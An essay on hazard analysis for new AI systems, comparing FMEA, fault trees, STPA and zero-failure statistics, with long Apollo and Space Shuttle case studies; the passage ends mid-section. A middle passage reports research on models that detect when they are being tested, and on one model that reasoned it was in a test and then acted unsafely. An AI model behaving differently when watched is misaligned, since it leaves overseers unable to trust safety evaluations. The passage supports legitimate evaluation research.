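# Choosing hazard analysis techniques for AI systems with no failure history

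## What hazard analysis does and what it needs to know

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, done before any harm occurs. *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* (Thomas, 2015) calls it "investigating a loss before it happens". Engineers use it on aircraft, spacecraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, ideally while the design can still change. The results help them decide what to redesign, where to add safeguards and whether to operate the system at all.

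Most hazard analysis techniques date from a time when systems were made of mechanical and electrical parts. An engineer could list the parts, knew from earlier machines how each kind tended to break, and often had a measured failure rate for it. Analysts know much less about a new AI system. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that there is little historical data on AI, and that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic because they fit billions of variables to data instead of assembling components designed for specific functions. How much these gaps matter depends on what the analysts are trying to learn.

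### Three separate jobs

A hazard analysis can do up to three jobs, which people often fail to distinguish. Finding hazards means listing them, for example that radioactive material could escape from a reactor. Showing how a hazard comes about means tracing a path to it, such as a pipe breaking, the emergency pumps having no power and the core overheating. Estimating likelihood means putting a number on how often that path would occur, such as once in ten thousand years of operation.

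Touzet and colleagues divide the work into scenario building, which maps the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihood and severity to them. Kaplan and Garrick similarly defined risk in 1981 as a triplet of what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet and colleagues hold that scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs. That is fair for a regulator who must weigh a risk against a benefit, but too strict for a designer. A designer who discovers that a software command could open a valve at the wrong moment can add an interlock without knowing how often that would happen. Finding hazards should also be a separate step from scenario building, because a team can carefully trace every hazard on its list and still have left one off.

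### Losses, hazards and failures

A loss is an outcome the analysts want to prevent, such as deaths, a destroyed vehicle or stolen data. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when outside conditions are unfavourable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the difference with a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the location of the nearest city. Engineers can't control either of these, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Brake failure is only a possible cause of a hazard, such as a car coming too close to an obstacle. A car can also come too close when its brakes work perfectly, and an analyst who starts from brake failure may miss those cases.

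A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or function can fail. For example, engineers can protect against a valve sticking open by adding a second valve in series, and against it sticking shut by adding one in parallel. A base rate is how often an event has happened per flight, year or use in comparable systems. New designs have no base rate of their own, and a calculated substitute can be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer of lithium-ion aircraft batteries that expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

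An emergent failure is a harmful behaviour that nobody can predict by examining each part separately. "Emergent" has two meanings here. Systems engineers use it for what arises when parts interact. NASA's Mars Polar Lander is a standard example. Its software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on its legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs produced a brief false signal, which engineers expected but the software requirements did not mention. Every component worked to its specification, but the software treated the false signal as a touchdown and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

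Machine-learning researchers call a behaviour emergent when it appears unexpectedly during training or as models grow. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples. OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the assessment process during training that aimed only at capability. As Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%.

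An analyst who compared the lander's sensor specification with its software requirements could, in principle, have spotted the conflict before launch. No such pair of documents exists for a behavior that a model learns in training, so an analyst cannot deduce that behavior from the design. The analyst can still ask what would follow if the model behaved in a particular way, or run the model and observe it.

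### Six techniques and their inputs

Some hazard analysis techniques work forward from a cause to its effects, and others work backward from a harm to its possible causes.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates to a 1949 US military procedure, works forward from a system's parts. The team lists every part and the ways it can fail, then traces each failure up to its effect on the whole system. To do this, the team must already know what the parts are and how such parts fail.

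To build a fault tree, the analyst must first choose one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and then work backward to the combinations of basic events that would produce it. A minimal cut set is a combination in which every event is needed to produce the top event. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) explains that the analyst needs failure rates only if they also want a probability for the top event.

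An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could follow, branching at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. To build one, analysts need a starting event and a list of the safeguards. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines event trees with fault trees and assigns probabilities to both, so it needs a figure for every basic event. Where no record exists, analysts may use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists.

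The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry. A team takes each intended function, for instance a flow of coolant through a pipe, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "other than" to find possible deviations. It then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. The team needs a clear statement of what the designers intended.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the newest of the six. It starts from losses and hazards and works down through a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which can occur even when no part has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) sorts them into four kinds: a command that is missing; one that causes a hazard when given; one that comes too early, too late or out of order; and one that stops too soon or lasts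 too long.

Of the six techniques, only PRA requires probabilities. But FMEA also depends on history, because it starts from a list of failure modes. Teikari observes that engineers know the failure modes of hardware fairly well from operating experience and manufacturers' instructions, while those of software are generally unknown and finding them takes the experience of software specialists. A team with a new AI model may therefore lack the list FMEA needs, even if it does without failure rates.

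Leveson and Thomas go further and argue that every technique that splits a system into parts or chains of events assumes the parts behave the same alone as together. They developed STPA, so they have a stake in the argument. The lander example does support the narrower point that a system can fail even when all its parts work.

### What a clean record can prove

Without a history of accidents, the nearest substitute is a record of tests, and the hope is that a long enough run without failures will show the system to be safe. How far it does so is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is

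(1 − p)ⁿ.

A clean record is unlikely if the failure rate p is large. Analysts usually rule out any p that would make the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" A thousand runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or three in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

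Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output from AI models. If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. More common harms need fewer prompts, and 299 without a harmful output are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. Kaur, who works in the research lab of a security company, concludes that current test sets are adequate for frequent harms but fall short by orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

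Aviation safety requirements can call for far more failure data than testing can supply. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Developers can test an AI model faster by running it on many short tasks at once, but a person or an automated system must also judge each result.

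The bound is easy to misuse, even when calculated correctly. It is the highest rate that the record does not rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts who adopt the upper bound out of caution and use it in further calculations may get a result that is not at all cautious. They prefer to combine the record with other knowledge of the system. This is sound advice for a new drug that resembles an old one, but there may be little other knowledge of a new kind of AI system.

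### When the record stops applying

The derivation needed independent trials and a constant p, and AI testing puts both under strain.

The independence assumption is the first to fail, because test writers often produce prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, but clustering always makes a record of no failures weaker evidence.

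p can stay constant only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered what happens when programmers repair a fault that testing has exposed. The repair may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault can be. They argue that one has to run the repaired version for a long time, without seeing a failure caused by the repair, to be confident that the program is even as reliable as it was before the last failure. On a strict reading of the 3/n formula, n goes back to zero after each repair. There is, if anything, less reason to keep the old count for AI systems, because developers change their models often and further training can alter behaviour well beyond the fault it was meant to fix.

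The record also has to come from the same kind of use. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that testers had no way to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another. Kaur argues more generally that if a model does harm only on a certain kind of request, which users send all the time but testers almost never sampled, a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use. To gauge how much test prompts might differ from real requests, Kaur compared the wording of two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests resemble real attacks.

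Unlike a pump or a relay, an AI system may also react to being tested. *EvalDetectBench* had 12 models read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Their scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that can tell the difference could behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

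It is less clear whether models act on the knowledge that they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models in charge of simulated robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may have had the most blatant hazards. *SayDo* reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then poured the chemical anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models that said they were under test behaved much as before. Nevertheless, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026),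 at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness of the tests too often for the results to be reliable.

The size of the effect hardly matters for the 3/n bound until somebody can measure it. The bound holds if p is the same in use as under test, and test results alone cannot show whether it is.

### Hazards without a number and hazards without a name

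Discussions of unknown risks tend to confuse not knowing how likely a hazard is with not having identified it at all. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, might delete a customer's database. A team that has identified this hazard may not know how likely it is, but can still keep backups, restrict the agent's permissions and require a person to approve deletions.

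A hazard that nobody has listed is a more serious problem, because no one designs a safeguard for it and a PRA leaves it out of the total, as if its probability were zero. Thomas's 2015 workshop includes an example. A pressurised tank had a relief valve and a backup valve, which the operator was to open if the first one stuck. A light on the console was meant to show that the first valve had opened, but its circuit detected only power at the valve, not the valve's position. One day the light came on, the valve stayed shut and the tank exploded. An extensive quantitative analysis had found it very unlikely that both valves would fail together, but nobody had analysed the wiring. Better data on valves would have made the analysis more precise but would not have revealed the problem with the light.

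Testers can estimate, up to a point, how much is missing from a list of failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from ecology. The more often a naturalist still finds new species, the more reason there is to think that many remain unseen. In the same way, a tester can bound the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure.

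In this method, an imaginary gambler makes a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level u. After each session, the gambler's money grows by a factor of up to 1 + u if nothing new turned up, and shrinks if something did. Once the money has grown twentyfold, the tester can reject a chance as high as u with 95% confidence. If the gambler makes the largest permitted bet each time and n sessions pass without a new kind of failure, this happens when (1 + u)ⁿ = 20. That puts u at about 3/n, which matches the rule of three. The full method spreads the money over bets of different sizes and starting times, so that a burst of new failures early on does not ruin the gambler. The tester can check the bound after every session and stop whenever it is low enough.

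Li, Hays and colleagues used records of about 5,000 real coding sessions to estimate the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure. An AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 kinds. The chance began at around 15% and fell slowly, and it took about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that it had dropped below 10%.

The certificate covers only the frequency of failures. It doesn't identify the unseen failures, and it counts a trivial formatting error the same as a wiped server. The paper acknowledges that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from an event too rare to appear in the sample if the harm is unbounded. The certificate also depends on the same conditions as the 3/n bound, except that the mix of test tasks can differ from real use if testers know exactly how it differs and reweight the results to compensate.

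Somebody has to think of rare and severe hazards, so a team needs to know how well each technique has helped people do that. That means knowing, for each past case, what the analysts found, what they missed, and whether the finding depended on failure data. Missed hazards include those the analysts listed but rated far too low, like the aircraft batteries, as well as those they never listed, like the wiring of the indicator light. If the analysts could have reached their finding without any failure rates, a team with a new AI system may be able to use the same technique.

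## Apollo: a discarded probability and a list of failure modes

Nobody had sent people to the Moon when NASA began the Apollo programme in 1961, so the mission had no base rate. But many of its parts had some history, because engineers had used similar valves, relays and batteries in missiles and aircraft. Apollo's analysts multiplied the parts' reliabilities together to estimate the chance of a successful mission. They also went through the parts one at a time, asking what would happen if each failed.

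### Multiplying the parts

The multiplication rule is known as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, an engineer on Germany's V-1 flying bomb who later joined Wernher von Braun's rocket team in the United States. It applies to parts in series, meaning that the system works only if every one of them works. If the parts fail independently, the reliability of the system is the product of theirs:

R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

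In a vehicle with 10,000 parts in series, the failure of any one part is enough to end the mission. If each part has a reliability of 0.9997, the chance of success is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and three parts fail per mission on average. Raising each part's reliability to 0.99999 increases the chance of success to about 90%, with one part failure every ten missions on average.

An analyst therefore has to know whether a part fails three times in 10,000 or once in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting the first figure takes about 10,000 trials of each kind of part without a failure, and supporting the second takes about 300,000. Firing a rocket valve 300,000 times was impractical. *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions* (Jones, 2015) reports that a military handbook of the 1960s gave failure rates for electronic parts, but that rates for mechanical parts became available only in the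 1970s and 1980s. Analysts had to choose failure rates themselves for much of Apollo's plumbing, and a careful engineer who is unsure of a rate tends to choose a high one. With 10,000 parts in series, overestimating each failure rate thirtyfold can lower the calculated chance of success from 90% to 5%.

The formula also leaves out backups. If a part with a reliability of 0.9997 has an independent spare, the chance that both fail is 0.0003², or about one in 11 million, and a vehicle made of 10,000 such pairs would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. George Low, who took over the Apollo spacecraft project after its fatal fire, recalled in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980) that the designers had used redundancy wherever they could. Ignoring that redundancy would have greatly underestimated the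 chance of success. Assuming perfect independence would have overestimated it, because a single event can disable several supposedly independent parts, which is called a common-cause failure.

People could reach very different answers because they had so much freedom in choosing the inputs. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, describes a dispute in July 1962 over the route to the Moon. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had found a table in which lunar rendezvous, the plan NASA favoured, had a higher probability of disaster than the two alternatives. Joseph Shea of NASA replied that the table contained an error and that other unfavourable figures rested on assumptions that were too pessimistic. Calculations by Shea's office gave all three routes about the same chance, but Wiesner was not persuaded.

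Three years later NASA was still multiplying the reliabilities of components to estimate the chance of a successful mission. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives goals of 0.90 for a successful lunar landing mission and 0.999 for crew safety. NASA divided the first goal among the rocket's three stages, its guidance unit, the command and service module and the lunar module, which engineers call apportionment. The contractors' current targets for these six ranged from 0.907 to 0.992. Together they gave 0.73 for mission success, with 0.96 for crew safety, both below the goals. The first stage shows how sensitive the result was to assumptions about components. Its contractor had assumed engines that would work 999 times in 1,000, which allowed a stage reliability of 0.95. When NASA substituted the lower goals in the engine contract, the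 figure dropped to 0.907.

These were targets for the contractors to meet, not evidence of how the hardware would perform. NASA planned to publish its first prediction-based figures for the lunar mission in the following issue.

### The estimate of less than 5 percent

The best-known Apollo estimate is far lower. According to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA probabilistic risk assessment put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". The agency's administrator stopped the work, fearing that such figures could do "irreparable harm". NASA's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide* (2002) says the calculation covered sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely to Earth. On that definition, a mission whose crew came home without landing would count as a failure.

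The evidence for this famous story is limited. NASA's guide introduces it with the words "Legend has it" and gives no figure. Jones, a NASA engineer writing half a century later, takes both the figure and the administrator's remark from a single later source and does not identify the analysts. General Electric may have done the work, but this is only a guess based on *Chariots for Apollo*, which records that NASA's administrator, James Webb, and his head of human spaceflight hired the company for reliability studies.

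The date of the ban is uncertain too. NASA's guide places the calculation early in the project, yet in July 1965 the reliability office was openly planning to predict mission success and crew safety. Either the ban came later than the guide implies, or it didn't cover all such work. Predictions for individual pieces of equipment certainly continued. *Dual 90 Channel Multiplexer Reliability Prediction* (Mansour, 1970), written ten months after the first landing, predicts the reliability of an electronic unit in Apollo's package of lunar experiments. Most likely, NASA's leaders stopped asking for, or stopped believing, a single probability for the whole mission.

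Another pessimistic estimate often appears beside this one. *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering* (Jones, 2019) recounts that a team led by Shea calculated early on that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. With crews of three, that is ten crews lost for every one that returned, or a success rate of about 9%. This roughly agrees with the figure of less than 5%, but the two estimates may share the same pessimistic assumptions, in which case the second adds little evidence.

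Apollo crews went on to make six landings in seven attempts. If every attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the probability of doing at least that well would have been

7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. So 5% cannot have been the chance for the spacecraft that flew. It could still have been a fair estimate for the design that the analysts had in front of them, because NASA kept changing that design, partly in response to what tests and accidents revealed. A forecast that frightens engineers into fixing a machine will look wrong afterwards.

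Apollo's flights were enough to discredit the pessimistic estimate, but far too few to show that the program was safe. At the usual 95% confidence level, six successes in seven attempts are compatible with a success rate as low as 48%. No astronaut died in flight on the 11 crewed missions, but that record is also compatible with a fatality rate of nearly one flight in four, far above the goal of one in a thousand.

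### Working through the list

Apollo engineers were already using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) while they were still computing reliabilities, so NASA's guide slightly simplifies the history when it says the agency relied on FMEA after the disappointing calculation. But FMEA did carry more weight in design decisions, and *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control* explains why. In it, Levine, who headed the reliability branch at NASA's centre in Houston, wrote that the centre tried to limit its dependence on "reliability numerics alone". For crew safety it instead used the rule that "no single failure shall mean loss of crew", and a second part of the rule held that no single failure should force the crew to abandon the mission. To apply the rule, engineers had to find every failure that could do either on its own.

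For each failure mode of an item such as a valve, engineers traced the effect on the subsystem, then on the mission and crew, and judged its criticality, or how much the effect mattered. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gives the purpose of the analysis as finding the items that contribute most to unreliability and to crew safety problems. As a last step, Levine wanted a response to every potential failure mode, whether a design change, a test, a quality check or some combination of them.

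One item that NASA listed in 1965 was the helium regulator in the service propulsion system, the spacecraft's main engine. The engine had no pumps to feed it. Helium from a high-pressure bottle pushed the fuel and oxidiser out of their tanks, and the regulator kept the helium at the right pressure. A worksheet for a single regulator might look like this:

| Item | Failure mode | Effect | Criticality | Action |
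|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium regulator | Sticks shut | Propellant stops reaching the engine | Loss of mission; loss of crew if the engine is needed to leave lunar orbit | Add a second regulator in parallel; test for sticking |
| Helium regulator | Sticks open | Pressure in the propellant tanks rises too far and may burst them | Loss of mission, possibly of crew | Add a second regulator in series; fit a relief valve |

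No entry in the table requires a probability. Analysts can add failure rates to refine the ranking, but an engineer who sees that one stuck regulator could strand three people in lunar orbit already has reason to add a second regulator.

For Apollo-Saturn 201, an uncrewed test flight, NASA listed the ten most critical single-point failures in each of four sections of the vehicle. Half of the 40 items concerned propulsion, and about half of those were valves. A quarter concerned guidance and navigation, including several gyroscopes, and the rest were electrical. NASA had not yet ranked the spacecraft's ten items, but designers and testers could use even an unranked list to decide where to look. Levine also suggested counting the remaining single-point failure modes, so that managers could measure progress without relying on an estimate of the chance of reaching the Moon.

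The landings don't prove that FMEA worked, because it was only part of the effort. In NASA's retrospective *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low gave most of the credit for the spacecraft's reliability to the depth and breadth of testing. FMEA and testing supported each other, though. Levine expected engineers to use the FMEA when they planned tests and when they decided what to do about failed hardware.

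### The fire and the oxygen tank

In January 1967, three astronauts were rehearsing a countdown on the launch pad when fire broke out in their capsule, later named Apollo 1. They died before anyone could get them out. According to Jones's 2015 paper, the review board thought a minor fault in equipment or wire insulation had probably started the fire, but never identified the fault. The cabin held pure oxygen and many combustible materials close to possible ignition sources. The organisations responsible for the test had not classified it as hazardous.

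An FMEA could easily have contained a row for damaged wire insulation, but an engineer would have had difficulty filling in the "effect" column. In ordinary air, a small short circuit might blow a fuse or disable an instrument. In the Apollo cabin, it could kill the crew because of the atmosphere and the surrounding materials, neither of which was a failed part. *Race with the Decade*, a chapter of NASA's history of the programme, explains that engineers had deliberately filled the cabin with oxygen at above normal pressure to check it for leaks.

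A fault tree would have been better suited to the problem. Its top event, "fire in the cabin", requires fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition together. Fuel and oxygen were present throughout the test, so an analyst could have concluded without any failure rates that only a source of ignition was missing. But somebody had to choose that top event, and NASA's people had more or less dismissed it. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that "none of us gave any serious consideration to a fire in the spacecraft". Shea, by then the manager of the spacecraft programme, recalled in Jones's 2019 account that he had once dismissed the subject, saying there would be no fire without a spark or an astronaut's cigarette.

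Fires in pure oxygen had already killed people elsewhere, so a relevant accident record existed even though Apollo 1 was a new spacecraft. NASA's analysts still missed the hazard. After the fire, NASA burned materials in test cabins under different gas mixtures and pressures, and in 1968 it adopted 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen for the launch pad. It could have run such tests earlier, because they didn't require knowing how often a wire would spark.

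Apollo 13's accident in April 1970 started with a component failure of the kind an FMEA lists. An oxygen tank in the service module had a heater with thermostat switches to turn it off if the tank got too hot. The switches were designed for 28 volts, but a change of procedure allowed ground crews to run them at 65. When the tank overheated a few days before launch, the higher voltage fused the switches closed, so the heater stayed on and damaged the insulation on the wires of a fan inside the tank. When the crew started the fans in flight, the wires short-circuited and the insulation caught fire. The tank ruptured and damaged the second oxygen tank, which also lost its contents.

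"Thermostat switch sticks closed" is a standard failure mode, and an analyst could have traced it to an overheated tank. A short circuit in the fan wiring could have had its own row. But a list of separate rows is poor at showing how failures are connected. Here, a mistake on the ground caused the switch to fail, which left hidden damage that caused the short circuit days later. A reliable failure rate for the switch would not have helped, since a rate measured at 28 volts does not apply at 65. The review board concluded that the accident was not a chance malfunction "in a statistical sense" and blamed an unusual combination of mistakes and a somewhat unforgiving design. The loss of both tanks was also a common-cause failure, so multiplying their separate chances of failing would have underestimated the risk of losing both.

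The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, written after the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, recommends FMEA for accidents that follow from a single event, event trees for chains of events, and fault trees for failures that have to coincide. In Low's experience, accidents in flight came from combinations of causes more often than from single causes, which suggests that many accidents are of the kind FMEA handles worst. FMEA is still worth doing. Apollo flew with thousands of potential single-point failures that engineers had examined, and nobody can count the accidents this prevented.

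The crew of Apollo 13 survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. Low credited the flight controllers' knowledge of the spacecraft and their practice in simulators, where trainers spent most of their time inventing failures. The controllers had rehearsed every element of the return, but never in that exact sequence. They could respond when the service module lost its oxygen without having foreseen the fused thermostat that led to it.

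### Was NASA right to drop the number?

There is a good case for discarding the estimate. It was badly wrong as a forecast of the missions that flew. Its inputs were guesses about thousands of parts, and modest changes in them could greatly alter the result. Jones (2015) attributes the very low probability of success to conservative component failure rates. Engineers' work to remove single-point failures and test hardware would help whatever the true probability was.

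Jones nevertheless regards the decision as a disaster and the fundamental cause of the Shuttle accidents. In his view, NASA took Apollo's success as proof that risk calculations were too pessimistic and that good engineering was enough. The head of Apollo reliability and safety concluded that "Statistics don't count for anything". NASA then designed the Space Shuttle without seriously estimating its overall risk, placed the crew beside the rockets instead of above them, and provided no launch escape system.

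That attributes too much to one decision. Jones also describes a Shuttle programme short of money and political support, whose managers exaggerated its performance to keep it going. Such managers could have ignored an unwelcome number, and they did ignore those that analysts later gave them. The Moon landings had also just discredited the 5% figure, so it probably would not have persuaded anyone to pay for an escape system.

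A better calculation might have helped designers choose between two layouts by showing which was riskier and why. Some errors in the part failure rates affect both layouts alike, so the comparison can be more reliable than either estimate alone. The reviewers who wrote after Challenger also wanted analysts to show their uncertainty as a curve instead of giving a single value. For Apollo, this would have produced a very wide range, perhaps from 5% to 90%, and a list of the assumptions responsible for it. Managers could have used these results to decide which parts to test next, but not to promise success or predict disaster.

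The administrator reportedly stopped the work for fear of how the public would react. If that is accurate, it is the most troubling part of the story, because that fear had nothing to do with whether the estimate was right and would have applied just as much to a good one. Poor data would have been a reason to improve the estimate or to publish it with a wide margin of error. NASA was justified in not basing decisions on the number, but it could have kept trying to estimate the probability.

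By 1985 NASA had made this habit a principle. In the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman quoted a NASA document which said that managers of crewed programmes preferred engineering judgement because their flights had a very high success rate, while uncrewed programmes used numerical probabilities. The crewed programmes had flown far too few missions for their success rate to justify that preference.

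## The Space Shuttle and early rockets: how far predicted risk fell short

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, the winged craft that carried the crew, with everyone on board. At launch, each orbiter was attached to an external fuel tank with two solid-fuel boosters. In January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of Challenger's boosters, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. In February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth because a piece of foam insulation from the tank had punctured its wing during launch.

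Apollo made too few flights to test its risk forecasts properly, but the Shuttle made enough to show that most early estimates of its risk were far too low. Near the end of the Shuttle programme, NASA also estimated what the risk had been at each stage, so the early estimates can be compared with these later figures.

### Estimates from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000

NASA needed a risk estimate because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium. According to Jones, the first study found the greatest danger in the solid boosters, which had a record of about one failure in 40 launches. NASA instead "decided to assume" a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give the same two figures for a study by the J. H. Wiggins Company,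 which is probably the study Jones describes.

NASA assumed that the Shuttle's boosters would be 25 to 250 times better than older ones. It was reasonable to expect some improvement in boosters for a crewed vehicle, but an Air Force review found "no quantitative justification at all" for assuming one that large. In 1983 R. K. Weatherwax, of the consulting firm SERA, made more use of failure records and estimated the risk of failure at about 1 in 35.

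Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers gave the most optimistic estimate of the chance of a fatal accident, 1 in 100,000 per launch. If they were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. Feynman, investigating the accident, found that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100.

The table gives the main estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a single flight. Most of the later estimates come from a longer version of the paper by Benjamin and colleagues. The last two come from *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues.

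| Date | Who made the estimate | Method | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Company | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Weatherwax | Failure records, applied to the Wiggins approach | About 1 in 35 |
| By 1986 | NASA managers | No known calculation for the whole vehicle | 1 in 100,000 |
| By 1986 | NASA engineers, according to Feynman | Rough judgement | About 1 in 100 |
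| 1995 | NASA | PRA limited to launch, landing and some systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | NASA | Similar PRA that did not integrate the vehicle's main elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2006 | NASA | Full PRA | 1 in 67 |
| 2009 | NASA | Full PRA, updated for repairs after Columbia | 1 in 85 |

The flight record rules out the lowest risk estimates. If the managers' estimate had been right, the probability of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. Even with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per flight, it would have been under 1%.

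Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 was the closest of the early calculations. At that rate, NASA would have lost 0.7 Shuttles on average in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. The estimate also relied the most on failure data, which came from other rockets. The Shuttle had no base rate of its own in 1983, but the other rockets' record was a better guide than the judgement of the people who set that record aside.

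### The risk at each launch, in hindsight

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of flight experience and the Shuttle's latest PRA to reconstruct the risk at important points in the programme. The model included what NASA had learned from both accidents, and the calculation for each date used the Shuttle's design at the time.

The reconstruction puts the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, gives this figure with a page reference to Hamlin's paper, and also gives 1 in 90 for a flight in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues repeat the 1 in 12 figure, which is better supported than the 1 in 9 reported in the press. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cited a *Florida Today* report that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen.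 That report appeared seven months before Hamlin presented the paper, so it may have used an earlier version of the analysis.

By the fifth flight the risk had risen to about 1 in 10. One likely reason is that this was the first flight without ejection seats, as The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making* describes. With a risk of 1 in 12 on each of the first four flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next twenty, NASA had about a 9% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. It did complete them, and its managers treated this luck as evidence of safety.

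Hamlin found that risk fell in steps rather than gradually with each flight, and that it hardly fell at all over the first 25 flights. Benjamin and colleagues report the size of some steps. The redesign after Challenger cut total risk by about 40%. In 1998, to comply with a federal directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam. More debris then struck the orbiter, and total risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia lowered it by about 35%.

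Hamlin and colleagues note that their 2009 estimate of 1 in 85 agrees well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts already knew about both accidents when they built the model behind the reconstruction. Even so, the reconstruction would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the managers' estimate to be right.

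### What NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam

Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. NASA had analyzed the boosters using failure mode and effects analysis and put the joint on its critical items list, which contained parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or the mission. Engineers had to write a "retention rationale" for each item, an argument for flying with it anyway.

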